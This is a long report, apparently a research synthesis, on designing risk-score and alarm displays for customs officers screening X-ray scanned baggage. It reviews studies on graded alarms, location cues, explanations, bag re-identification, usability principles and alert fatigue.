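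The system also gave the middle messages to images that were harder to search. This means its output was least certain on the images where the students were also likely to struggle, so the system and the students couldn't help each other much.

Chance is another possible explanation, because each reliability group had only six students. The study recruited 21 people and analysed data from 18. It excluded one for scoring below the system's accuracy, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other two. The exclusion is awkward because, by d′, the average student with the graded alarm at 90% also did worse than the system. The conference's abstract page for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* also gives different statistics from the full text, including an overall difference between the two alarms that is significant there but not in the full text. Both versions report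 that the effect of the alarm type depended on reliability, so that is the result worth retesting with more people.

The students also never worked without an alarm. Zhou estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of about 2 on their own. If that is right, they did slightly worse with the two-level alarm at 70% reliability, where d′ was about 1.8, than they would have done with no alarm. A customs service considering such a system needs a comparison of performance with and without the alarm more than it needs one between the students and the machine.

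### Earlier research on graded alarms

Most earlier work is more favourable to grading. Some of the theory behind it comes from *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which models a machine that raises alarms and a person who checks them, using partly the same noisy evidence. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best hit and false alarm rates on its own. In the model, this was not the best threshold for the machine and the person together, because their joint performance also depended on how the person monitored and how busy they were. The paper analyses thresholds and does not compare alarm formats, but its result makes grading attractive because a second threshold lets the designer keep the first one low, so as to miss little, and still mark the cases that most deserve a busy person's time.

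*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, by Wiczorek and Manzey, compared a two-level alarm with a graded one in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The two-level alarm was right 43% of the time, and participants acted on about 70% of its alarms. The graded version split the same alarms into a higher and a lower level. Participants acted on 99% of the higher-level alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and on 31% of the lower-level alarms, which were right 29% of the time. They trusted the graded version more and completed more orders with it.

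Some participants could also check the raw data before acting, much as an officer can look at the X-ray image. They checked 92% of the two-level alarms but only 37% of the top-level graded alarms. Checking improved decisions with both types of alarm, but reduced the number of orders only with the two-level alarm. An officer who has to watch a screen and talk to travellers might save time in the same way, although a suitcase is far harder to check than a chemical container.

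In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with two, three and four levels, using 44 students in the same simulated plant. Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The whole gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs, as students missed just as many faulty containers when there were more levels.

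The students with four levels acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and 1 of 34 yellow warnings, so most of them treated yellow as if it were green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well. The Berlin group later tested this. People with the stricter two-level alarm missed fewer faulty containers than people with either graded alarm, although the alarm itself missed more. The people with the two-level alarm acted on nearly every alarm because most were correct.

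### Which result applies to customs?

The machine in that comparison of two, three and four levels had almost the same sensitivity as the metro system at 80% reliability (a d′ of 1.7 against 1.68), and prevalence was 30% in both studies. Grading the alarm reduced errors in Berlin but made no reliable difference in the metro task. The Berlin students had only the alarm to go on and were doing sums at the same time. The metro students had the X-ray image, 9 seconds and no other task, so the wording of the alarm mattered less.

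The share of correct alarms may explain much of the remaining difference. In Berlin, the alarm went off for 68 of 100 containers and was usually wrong, so extra alarm levels had plenty of room to help separate false alarms from correct ones. At 90% reliability, the metro alarm flagged 34 of 100 bags and was right about 79% of the time.

A customs officer has an image to look at, as the metro students did, but also has other work and gets mostly false alarms, as in Berlin. Because contraband is rare, 90% accuracy means something very different at customs than it did in the metro study. The metro system, also 90% accurate, did better with a two-level alarm, but that doesn't show that a customs system with the same accuracy should use one.

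Suppose the 90% metro system kept its hit and false alarm rates on 10,000 arriving bags, of which 1 in 200 is loaded. The two-level alarm would flag about 1,040 bags, and 45 of them would be loaded. The graded alarm would divide the same 1,040 as follows:

| Message | Bags | Loaded | Share loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 466 | 40 | 1 in 12 |
| Warning | 574 | 5 | 1 in 115 |

If the break-even probability is 2%, officers should open the "Danger" bags and release the "Warning" bags. The two-level alarm combines these two groups, so officers who follow it open 574 more bags and make only 5 more finds.

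A two-level alarm with the stricter threshold would give officers the same 466 bags. The middle level is therefore useful only if officers treat those bags differently, such as by taking a second look at the image or asking the traveller a question. If they would release the bags anyway, it only gives them more to read. If officers sometimes have time for extra inspections, the middle level also shows them which bags to open next.

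### Do people use the number?

Showing the score as a number keeps the most information, but people may not use it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to decide whether a field of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. A decision aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In two of the three experiments, it also showed the strength of its evidence as a number, as in "Orange 2.14". The aid improved d′, a measure of how well people told the two kinds of field apart, by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number and by 0.55 in the one without it, so the number made no detectable difference. In all three experiments, people tended to do worse than if they had always accepted the aid's answer.

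One objection is that nobody could be expected to understand "2.14". Participants were told only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. If both colours were equally common, the experimenters' method of generating the ratings meant that 2.14 corresponded to odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, and 0.14 to odds of only 3 to 2. Officers shown an arbitrary index would have the same trouble interpreting it.

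A follow-up study, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), weakens the objection. It used the same kind of aid and showed the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. A further experiment used words, with or without a visual scale. People performed about equally well with every format, and well below the statistical ideal, so better wording alone is unlikely to improve an officer's decisions much. The quality of the aid does matter. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley), aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell signal from noise.

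The number could still help customs officers choose which flagged bags to open first, since that choice depends on the order of the scores. The participants never had to make that choice because they judged every picture, one at a time. Software could also do the ranking, show the officer the next bag to open, and provide the number on request.

### Showing where the item is

A location cue shows the officer where the suspicious object is, which an overall score does not. It also makes a weak alarm quicker to check, because the officer can start with one object instead of the whole suitcase.

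*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students with no screening experience. Participants had up to 20 seconds to search each greyscale image for a gun or knife, and half the images contained one. Half of each group had an aid with three settings and could switch between them at any time. The first setting gave no help, the second put a red frame around the whole bag with the word "Target", and the third put the frame around the suspected item. The aid was right 75% of the time and flagged every bag that contained a weapon.

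| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Items correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The students improved clearly with the aid, but the screeners hardly improved at all. Even with the aid, the students did far worse than screeners without it. Both groups mostly kept some form of help switched on, though 3 of the 15 screeners who had the aid left it off throughout. The settings chosen by the two groups did not differ reliably. Because the participants chose their own settings, the experiment can't show whether a frame around the item works better than a frame around the bag.

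Screeners who used the aid agreed with it more often than the students did. They acted on 76% of its alarms (compliance), compared with 58% for the students. When the aid displayed "No target", they treated the bag as clean 96% of the time (reliance), compared with 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already decided, while the students used it to decide. A simpler possible explanation is that screeners who recognise a gun will agree with a correct alarm whether or not they have looked at it, so agreement alone does not show that they were following the aid.

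A customs officer who has found hundreds of cartons of cigarettes may still be a novice with sea cucumbers, having never seen one on a scan. If the results carry over, location cues should help officers most with the goods they rarely see, and a label such as "possible dried animal" next to the frame would probably help too. But a frame in the wrong place can draw attention away from the real item.

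### Colours, words and figures

Experiments support only some of the usual advice on visual coding, and none of them tested customs officers. The Berlin results support using few levels, ideally one for each action the officer can take. The dot experiments suggest that a number's format matters little. The advice below comes from general practice in display design or from reasoning about the customs task, and researchers still need to test it on that task.

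A coloured risk band should also carry a word or a distinct shape, because about 1 man in 12 of European descent has trouble telling some colours apart, usually red and green. The metro and Berlin displays both paired colours with words, but neither experiment tested the colours without them. Scanners also use colour in the image to show materials, typically orange for organic matter and blue for metal, so an orange risk band is safer in a bar beside the image than as a tint over the suitcase.

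"Danger" is a poor label for a risk level at which 11 bags in 12 are clean. It also suggests a threat to the officer, when the concern may be undeclared food. "Inspect" names the action but sounds like an order. "Higher risk: about 1 in 12" leaves the officer more room to decide but takes longer to read.

Guides to communicating risk often recommend frequencies such as "1 in 20" over percentages such as "5%". A frequency makes it easier to picture the 19 clean bags and to remember what the figure refers to. But frequencies are hard to compare when the second number changes. Few people can tell at a glance how much riskier "1 in 12" is than "1 in 115". If officers have to rank bags, it is easier to use percentages or frequencies with a fixed base, such as "8 in 100" and "1 in 100".

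Decimals can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose officers have opened 100 bags with a certain score and found contraband in 5. The true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so displaying "4.7%" is misleading. Customs would need to inspect nearly 30,000 such bags to estimate a 5% risk to within a quarter of a percentage point. "About 5%" reflects the evidence better, and wide bands are better still while there are few inspection records.

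The display should also separate "low risk" from "not assessed". A bag can lack a score because the scan failed, because the software could not match the suitcase to a passenger, or because the software was not trained on the goods inside. If the screen shows green, a zero or an empty space in these cases, the officer will reasonably assume the bag is low risk. A grey, hatched field with the words "Scan failed" prevents that. Where the system has checked only some kinds of goods, the screen can name them, for example "Low risk for drugs and tobacco; food not assessed". An officer who then sees a traveller arriving from a farm knows that the score does not cover any food in the bag.

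## What else must the officer see and be able to do?

An officer who sees 6% next to a suitcase still has to find the suitcase, know what to search it for and decide before its owner leaves. The screen should answer the questions the officer has at that moment.

| Officer's question | What the screen can show | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which bag is this? | Photographs from the belt, the tag number and how certain the match is | The officer stops the wrong traveller |
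| Why did the system flag it? | One to three short reasons, each with its source | The officer can only obey the score or ignore it |
| What should I look for? | A frame on the X-ray image and a name for the suspected goods | The search takes longer or misses the item |
| How long do I have? | The bag's last known position | The officer rushes needlessly or decides too late |
| What happens if I do nothing? | A line stating the default | Flagged bags leave without anyone choosing to release them |

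CORDIS's *Intelligent system for improved efficiency and effectiveness* lists a user requirements specification among BAG-INTEL's public documents, but no test of the officer's screen. Advice on such a screen must therefore come from general usability principles, customs systems for other traffic, and experiments on people doing other tasks.

The last question in the table is what happens if the officer makes no decision. If the officer is busy with someone else, the owner of the flagged suitcase walks out with it, and customs has released the bag without a decision. American remote screening has a similar default for connecting bags. The interface can show the default with a line such as "No decision: bag leaves". If a gate instead sent every flagged bag to inspection unless an officer intervened, the alarm would become an automated decision.

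The bag's position, such as "On carousel 3" or "Approaching exit 2", is probably a more useful way to show how much time is left to decide than a countdown. A countdown in seconds depends on a guess about how fast the traveller will walk.

### The right score on the wrong bag

The score, the frame and the reasons all apply to the bag that went through the scanner. If the exit cameras match them to a different suitcase, the officer sees an assessment that is accurate for the scanned bag but not meant for the one at the exit. The officer may not notice the error from the X-ray image, because two suitcases of the same make have the same shell, handle and wheels.

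Such mistakes can be common even with good cameras. Suppose the cameras recognise 90% of flagged bags and wrongly match 2% of all other bags to a flagged one. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, they would pick out 661 of the 734 flagged bags and 185 wrong ones, so 22% of the alerts at the exit would concern the wrong suitcase. If customs raised the threshold until the system flagged only 100 bags, the cameras would pick out 90 of them and 198 wrong ones. If 20 of those 100 bags held contraband, officers would see a risk of about 20% but find contraband in only about 6% of the bags they stopped. The rarer flagged bags are, the more accurate the matching has to be, for the same reason that rare contraband makes most alarms false.

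The officer therefore needs to know how certain the match is, and a similarity score is a poor guide because it measures only how alike two pictures look. Barletta and colleagues show examples of their system choosing the wrong bag with a similarity of about 78% or more. An officer who took "78% match" to mean a 78% chance of having the right bag would be making the same mistake as with an uncalibrated risk score. According to CORDIS, BAG-INTEL's partners have written a first version of algorithms for assessing re-identification risk. If the partners check the output against bags whose tags staff have read, the algorithms could supply a real probability. The screen would only need to show "Match uncertain: check tag".

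Photographs let the officer check the match directly. Zhang and colleagues note that the same bag can look different on the belt and at the exit because the lighting changes its colour, a trolley or another bag hides part of it, or movement blurs the picture. Stickers and ropes that travellers attach are often better clues than colour or shape. The screen should therefore show several views from the belt next to the live picture, large enough for the officer to see a sticker.

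It can also help to show the second-best match. In Barletta and colleagues' test, when the first match was wrong, the right bag was one of the next four candidates about 70% of the time. When two candidates score almost the same, an officer who sees both photographs can choose between them. Most bags in the test set had only one to three stored pictures, and the researchers expect a better shortlist with six or more.

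The printed baggage tag identifies a bag more reliably than its appearance does. Airlines already use tags to track bags, and a resolution of IATA, their trade association, requires tracking at four points, the last on arrival. If customs links the tag number to the scan at the belt, an officer at the exit can read the tag with a handheld device and compare the numbers in a second or two. When the tag is missing or unreadable, the officer has to use the photographs instead.

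A handheld device is also useful when the person who studies the X-ray image sits in a back room and a colleague stops the traveller. The colleague needs the photographs, the tag number, the framed image and the name of the suspected goods, because a radio message such as "black suitcase, exit 2" would match too many bags. Vanderlande's *AR Bag Finder* describes a related product for ground handlers, an app that reads several tags in one camera view and displays each bag's status on top of its picture. The description gives no test results, but the same idea could help an officer pick one suitcase out of a loaded trolley.

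Linking a bag to a person can also introduce errors. *Tracking Passengers and Baggage Items Using Multiple Overhead Cameras at Security Checkpoints* (2020) reports correct links for more than 90% of passengers and their belongings in all but one of its datasets. Errors could arise when passengers left their bags and came back later. Passengers also do this at a carousel, where one person may watch the whole family's luggage.

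Officers need a way to report that the suitcase in front of them is not the one the system flagged. If the only buttons are "Inspect" and "Release", an officer who notices the mistake will press "Release". The system may then close the case for the flagged suitcase, which is still somewhere in the hall. If the officer opens the wrong suitcase and finds nothing, the database may record a false alarm for the flagged one, which nobody opened. A third button, "Wrong bag", avoids both problems by putting the flagged suitcase back on the search list.

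### How Lithuanian customs matches scans to wagons

*Smarter Screening*, a case study on the World Trade Organization's website, describes Lithuanian Customs' DIRVA system, which analyses X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons. DIRVA does not handle baggage, but its users have most of the same questions as officers deciding whether to inspect a bag.

When all border posts are open, analysts have about 1,000 images a day to review. A train can have around 60 wagons, each with its own customs documents, and analysts get up to 30 minutes for the whole train, or about 30 seconds per wagon. Before DIRVA, they matched declarations to wagons by hand, comparing wagon numbers, documents and scan dates. They also had to judge whether each poor image needed to be retaken, and new scans often interrupted their work. A matching error could send inspectors to the wrong wagon while a high-risk one passed.

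DIRVA opens a case for each scan and first checks the image quality. If the image is unusable, the system gives the reason for a rescan. It then identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of wagon, and selects the detection software for it. Next it reads the vehicle's number from the pictures, comparing both sides of a wagon where possible, and looks up the declaration, using the scan date as a further check. Finally, it searches for anomalies. Analysts see a risk score as a percentage, a box around any item that may be undeclared, and a list of vehicles ranked by risk. They decide whether to rescan and whether to inspect, and the inspection results go back into the system.

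A baggage system could copy this order of checks, because a score is useless if it comes from a spoiled image or is recorded under the wrong number, however good the detector is. For suitcases, the equivalent of comparing a wagon's two sides is comparing the tag with the photographs, since each identifies the bag separately. If they disagree, the officer should settle that before considering the score.

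Other parts of the design carry over less well. Most travellers hand in no written declaration, so officers often have nothing to compare the scan with. The analysts work at headquarters, where they can see scans from all the border posts but can't question a driver.

DIRVA took about two years to develop and introduce and cost about €2.2 million, including tax and maintenance under warranty. TED (2023), the EU's register of public contracts, lists eight bids and dates the contract with the developer, Novian Systems, to 30 October 2023. Analysts tried pilot versions before the launch, and users had a week of training. The project is good evidence that a customs service can have such a display built around its own work. Lithuanian Customs would have to compare analysts working with and without the display to learn whether it leads to more finds.

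### Which reasons can an officer use in seconds?

People read roughly four words a second. An officer with five seconds for the whole screen can read a four- or five-word reason and still have time to look at the image, while a 40-word paragraph would take about ten seconds.

A short reason is of little use if the officer can't check it. "Dense block, lower left" directs the officer to a place in the image, where they may see that the block is a stack of books. "Ticket bought today" gives the officer something to ask the traveller about. "Scan 57%, dog 29%, intelligence 14%" only describes how the system weights its sources, and the officer has nothing to compare it with.

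*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, similarly distinguishes between remedies for overreliance, which includes accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Some remedies encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, while others explain the system or state how certain it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI. People who used its explanations more reported relying on it more, though this link was weak (a correlation of 0.26). Neither link shows causation, since people who distrust a system may look at the evidence more.

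### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation should help officers follow correct alarms and dismiss false ones. The most direct recent test suggests that explanations mainly make people agree with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. Participants saw an AI system's assessment of each price, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw a short written explanation.

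| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row is statistically reliable, but the small fall in the second could be due to chance. Explanations slightly improved participants' decisions because they led participants to agree more often with a system that was usually right. Participants did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Even the most successful group, which saw all the information the experiment offered, was right only 67% of the time, while accepting every answer from the system would have scored 75%.

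In customs, more agreement would have a different effect. If 1 alarm in 20 is correct, officers who follow 20 more alarms will, on average, make one find and 19 needless inspections. That may still be worthwhile if the break-even probability is 2%, but customs could get the same result without explanations by telling officers to open every flagged bag. An explanation is worth showing only if it helps officers identify the 19 false alarms.

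Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have failed because they offered no new evidence about the car. The text described how the AI had reached its answer, which does not make the answer easier to verify. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments in which AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that when people had chosen wrongly and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in about a third of cases. Written explanations were the most misleading format for people without experience of AI, while bar charts were the most misleading for people with it, so a customs service can't assume that one format is safe for all its officers.

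#### When the sources agree

The car experiment also tested something close to BAG-INTEL's combined score. Half the participants saw the AI's answers from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall answer. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall answer was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial answers agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the overall answer was right.

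Participants treated it as confirmation anyway. When the partial answers agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial answers disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The wrong-advice figures come from only eight cars in each category, so their exact size is uncertain.

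When a scanner and an independent dog both flag a bag, their agreement is real evidence, and the officer is right to become more willing to open it. The car experiment is closer to two programs reading the same scan, because both partial answers came from the same AI model and could share the same errors. The screen should therefore combine the results of two programs that read the same scan into one line, labelled "Scan", and show the dog's result on a separate line.

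When sources disagree, the interface should show the officer what the disagreement means. If it shows only "Scan: alarm. Dog: no alert", the officer has to work out which source to believe. If it shows "Scan alarm, no dog alert: about 1 in 100", based on the earlier figures, the officer can see that the bag is below the 2% break-even probability. Mishra and colleagues similarly propose stating what a disagreement implies for reliability, or explaining why the sources disagree, but they did not test either proposal.

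*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises an earlier finding that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. A contradiction within an explanation may be easier to notice than two differing verdicts. The same summary warns that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text, and that the two together are doubly misleading. For example, if the software draws a frame around a harmless block and labels it "possible tobacco", the officer gets two wrong cues that appear to support each other.

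None of these participants were customs officers. The car buyers had at least 20 seconds per advertisement and never learned whether they were right. Officers have less time, but they see what each opened bag contains, and that feedback might teach them which reasons to trust, at least for the kinds of alarm they see often.

### Applying usability principles to the controls

Two widely used sets of principles help in designing the rest of the screen. The seven principles in the international standard ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2020), are suitability for the user's tasks, self-descriptiveness, conformity with user expectations, learnability, controllability, robustness against use errors, and user engagement. The other set is the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics* (2024),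 Nielsen explains that the final list of 1994 came from a statistical analysis of usability problems in development projects.

Both sets are good for predicting where software will confuse people or slow them down, but much less useful for predicting whether an officer will weigh a risk score sensibly. ISO states that its standard does not cover the specifics of safety-critical systems or AI features.

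The first heuristic in *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a summary from Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy Nielsen co-founded, is to keep system status visible through appropriate and timely feedback. If a camera fails, for example, the display should change from "Approaching exit 2" to "Last seen at carousel 3, 2 minutes ago". An old position that looks current could send the officer to the wrong end of the hall.

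The summary also recommends words that users know. Officers talk about tobacco, cash and protected species, so a label such as "Possible cash: check declaration" is better than "Class 7 anomaly". The words should also be the same on every device. If the fixed screen has "Release" and the handheld device has "Clear", a new officer may wonder whether "Clear" lets the bag go or only removes the message.

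The screen should keep the current bag in place until the officer decides or the bag leaves, and show new arrivals in a queue at the side. If the screen switched to a newly flagged bag just as the officer reached for "Release", the officer would release the new bag without having looked at it.

Officers will sometimes press the wrong button, so they need a way to reverse a decision. An "Undo" button is probably better than asking "Are you sure?" after every decision, because people who see that question 200 times a day soon confirm without reading it. Undo works only while the traveller is in the hall, so the button should disappear once the traveller leaves. Otherwise, an officer who pressed it would believe that someone could still stop the bag.

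Keeping the number of steps low matters more here than in most office software. ISO lists unnecessary steps among the problems its principles help to prevent. If opening the photographs takes three taps of a second each, the officer spends most of a five-second decision on tapping. Everything the officer needs for an ordinary decision should be visible at once, with travel records and extra views of the scan one tap away.

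Finally, inspecting and releasing should be equally easy. If "Inspect" is a large red button and "Release" is in a menu, the design favours inspection whatever the score. Requiring a typed reason for only one choice favours the other. Both buttons should be the same size and need one tap, and the system should preselect neither. Equal access follows from ISO's principle of controllability, although neither set of principles was written for deciding whether to accept a machine's advice.

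### An example screen for one suitcase

The following illustrative screen shows the suitcase with a score of 6% and a dense block in one corner. Nobody has tested the screen, and no customs service is known to use it.

| Part of the screen | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Top left | A live picture from the exit next to three photographs from the belt; "Tag ends 4471. Match uncertain: check tag" |
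| Top right | "Higher risk: about 6 in 100", and below it "Inspect from 2 in 100" |
| Centre | The X-ray image, with a frame around the block and the label "Possible tobacco" |
| Below the image | "Scan: dense block, lower left"; "Dog: not on duty"; "Travel data: nothing unusual"; "Food: not assessed" |
| Status line | "Approaching exit 2. No decision: bag leaves" |
| Bottom | "Inspect" and "Release", equal in size, and a smaller button, "Wrong bag" |

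The photographs are at the top left, where officers who read from left to right are likely to look first, because the score is irrelevant if the suitcase is the wrong one. The live picture and one of the photographs both show a red strap on the handle, which makes a match more likely but does not prove it.

The interface shows "Dog: not on duty" because the absence of a dog leaves the risk unchanged, whereas a dog that had sniffed the suitcase without reacting would have lowered it. The interface also includes a line for the travel data, which add nothing to the case against the bag, so that the officer can see that the suspicion rests on the scan alone.

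The officer now looks at the framed block. If it is clearly a stack of books, the officer releases the bag with one tap on "Release", and "Undo" stays on the screen until the traveller has left. If the officer can't tell what it is, tapping "Inspect" sends the photographs, the tag number and the framed image to a colleague's handheld device at exit 2. The status line changes to "Sent to exit 2", then to "Received" when the colleague opens the message. The colleague stops the traveller and reads the tag. If the number ends in 4471, the colleague starts searching in the lower left corner of the suitcase. If it doesn't, the colleague presses "Wrong bag", apologises to the traveller and looks for the other suitcase with a red strap.

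## Why do officers stop responding to alarms?

An officer who releases one flagged suitcase after another may have learned from weeks of false alarms to expect another one. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. The officer may also be short of time, because three more alarms came in while the first bag was still open. Or the officer may have looked at each image, seen a stack of books and been right to release the bag.

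Officers may stop responding to alarms because they distrust them, because they have too many to handle, or because they soundly judge that a bag doesn't need inspection. In the records, all three look like alert fatigue, in which officers respond to fewer alarms after receiving many, most of them false. Alarms that are right more often would help with distrust, and fewer alarms or more officers would help with overload, but sound judgement needs no remedy.

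Customs can partly tell the causes apart by comparing quiet and busy hours. If officers respond to alarms in quiet hours but not when three flights land together, the likely cause is overload. If they dismiss just as many alarms in quiet hours as in busy ones, the cause is distrust or sound judgement, and customs has to open some of the bags behind those alarms to find out which.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

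False alarms can reduce compliance (acting on an alarm) because they give officers a reason to doubt the next one. Misses instead affect reliance (treating a bag as clean when there is no alarm), since officers have reason to doubt that a bag is clean just because the system didn't flag it.

Customs officers get plenty of evidence that the system raises false alarms but almost none that it misses contraband. In the earlier example, 1 alarm in 20 is correct, so an officer who has opened 100 flagged bags has found about 95 of them clean. The system also left about 9,270 other bags unflagged, and 12 or 13 of those held contraband, but nobody knows about these misses because the travellers have gone home.

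Lowering the alarm threshold produces more false alarms, which make officers less likely to act on alarms. It also means the system misses fewer threats, which makes each remaining miss easier for officers to overlook. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this combination at airport checkpoints, where most alarms are false and nearly every bag that doesn't trigger an alarm is clean.

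### Three detectors with different error rates

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested how 122 airport screeners responded to three detectors of different quality. The screeners searched simulated cabin baggage for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. The detectors drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each alarm was correct. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre behind the study, gives the figures for each detector.

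| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of correct alarms | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | About 30% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | About 50% | 48% |
| First detector, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | About 30% | 32% |

The first detector found four times as many explosives as the last one, yet screeners acted on its alarms about equally often. Their response rate followed the share of alarms that were correct rather than the share of explosives the detector found.

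With the first detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic mass. This is better evidence of distrust than the close match between the last two columns, which would also appear if screeners acted on every correct alarm and dismissed every false one. Screeners did much better with complete bombs, which have parts that a trained person can recognise, and found 79% to 88% of them depending on the detector.

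The screeners acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones. The final false alarm rate was similar with all three detectors, although the first raised four times as many false alarms as the others. But the screeners also dismissed some correct alarms and let explosives through. If people act on half the correct alarms from a detector with an 86% hit rate, they find only 43% of the explosives through those alarms. They would find more this way with a detector that has a 60% hit rate if they acted on more than 72% of its correct alarms.

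The rounded figures imply that 8 or 9% of the images showed explosives. If 1 bag in 200 contained explosives, about 2%, 6% and 2% of the three detectors' alarms would be correct. Nobody has tested how officers respond to alarms that are wrong this often when the goods are also hard to recognise. Huegli and colleagues recommend that when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, people get clear instructions on how to respond. This would nearly always apply in customs.

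### Bombs in electronic devices

The 2022 experiment made the task harder for some screeners by leaving laptops and other devices inside full bags instead of placing them in trays. Airports want to allow this because unpacking devices slows the queue. The researchers tested 100 screeners from one airport and analysed data from 98. One group saw devices in trays without a detector, a second saw devices in trays with a detector, and a third saw devices inside bags with the same detector.

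Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all built into devices. The detector was designed to detect only explosives. It flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 images without a bomb, so 26% of its alarms were correct. The screeners knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

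| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the alarm when there was a bomb | 58% | 46% |
| Acted on the alarm when there was no bomb | 13% | 8% |
| Missed the bomb when there was no alarm | 60% | 82% |

When devices stayed in bags, screeners ignored more than half of the correct alarms. They also missed most of the bombs that the detector missed. Together, the screeners and the detector found about 40% of the bombs in bags and about 50% of those in trays, while the detector alone flagged 75%.

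Screeners still found more bombs in trays with the detector than without it, though their false alarm rate nearly doubled. It did not affect the detection of guns, which screeners found easily. No group searched bags without the detector, so the experiment can't show whether it helped with bags.

Huegli and colleagues call the result a moderate cry wolf effect, made worse by difficult images. But distrust may not be the main cause, because the screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire were not significantly related to how often they followed the alarms. Screeners who can't see a bomb inside the red frame may dismiss the alarm because they trust their own eyes, whatever they think of the detector. That would still be a mistake here, since about 1 in 6 of the bag alarms they dismissed were for a real bomb.

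A later experiment supports the idea that officers' response to alarms depends on what they can see for themselves. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners looked for bombs that trained people recognise well, using a detector with the same 75% hit rate. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, more than the detector did alone, and acted far more often on correct alarms than on wrong ones. However, 60% of this detector's alarms were correct, compared with 26% in the experiment with devices, so the more reliable alarms may also have contributed.

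This suggests that customs officers will judge alarms well for cartons of cigarettes, which have a familiar shape, and poorly for powders or dried animals. Officers also see what each opened bag contains, whereas the screeners received no feedback during the main test. How readily the screeners dismissed alarms is probably a weaker guide to customs, because they were looking for bombs.

### When is it reasonable to dismiss an alarm?

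Suppose officers responded to the 734 alarms in the earlier example at the same rates as the screeners did for devices in bags, acting on 46% of correct alarms and 8% of false ones. They would open 73 bags and find contraband in 17. They would release the other 661 flagged bags, 20 of which held contraband.

Dismissing these alarms was a mistake, because staff were free to open more bags and the released bags had an average risk of 3%, above the 2% break-even probability. An inspector reviewing the day might still praise the officers, because they found contraband in nearly a quarter of the bags they opened. If an inspection cost €60, the break-even probability would be 6%, and the same dismissals would be reasonable on average.

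Customs can't tell whether officers are judging well from the number of ignored alarms alone. It also needs to know how risky the bags they release are and what else officers could do with the time an inspection would take.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience with ignored alerts than customs services do. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can follow or override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can exceed 90%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates for drug interaction warnings of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

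The 87% of warnings that doctors ignored included some that were not useful. At one large academic hospital in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

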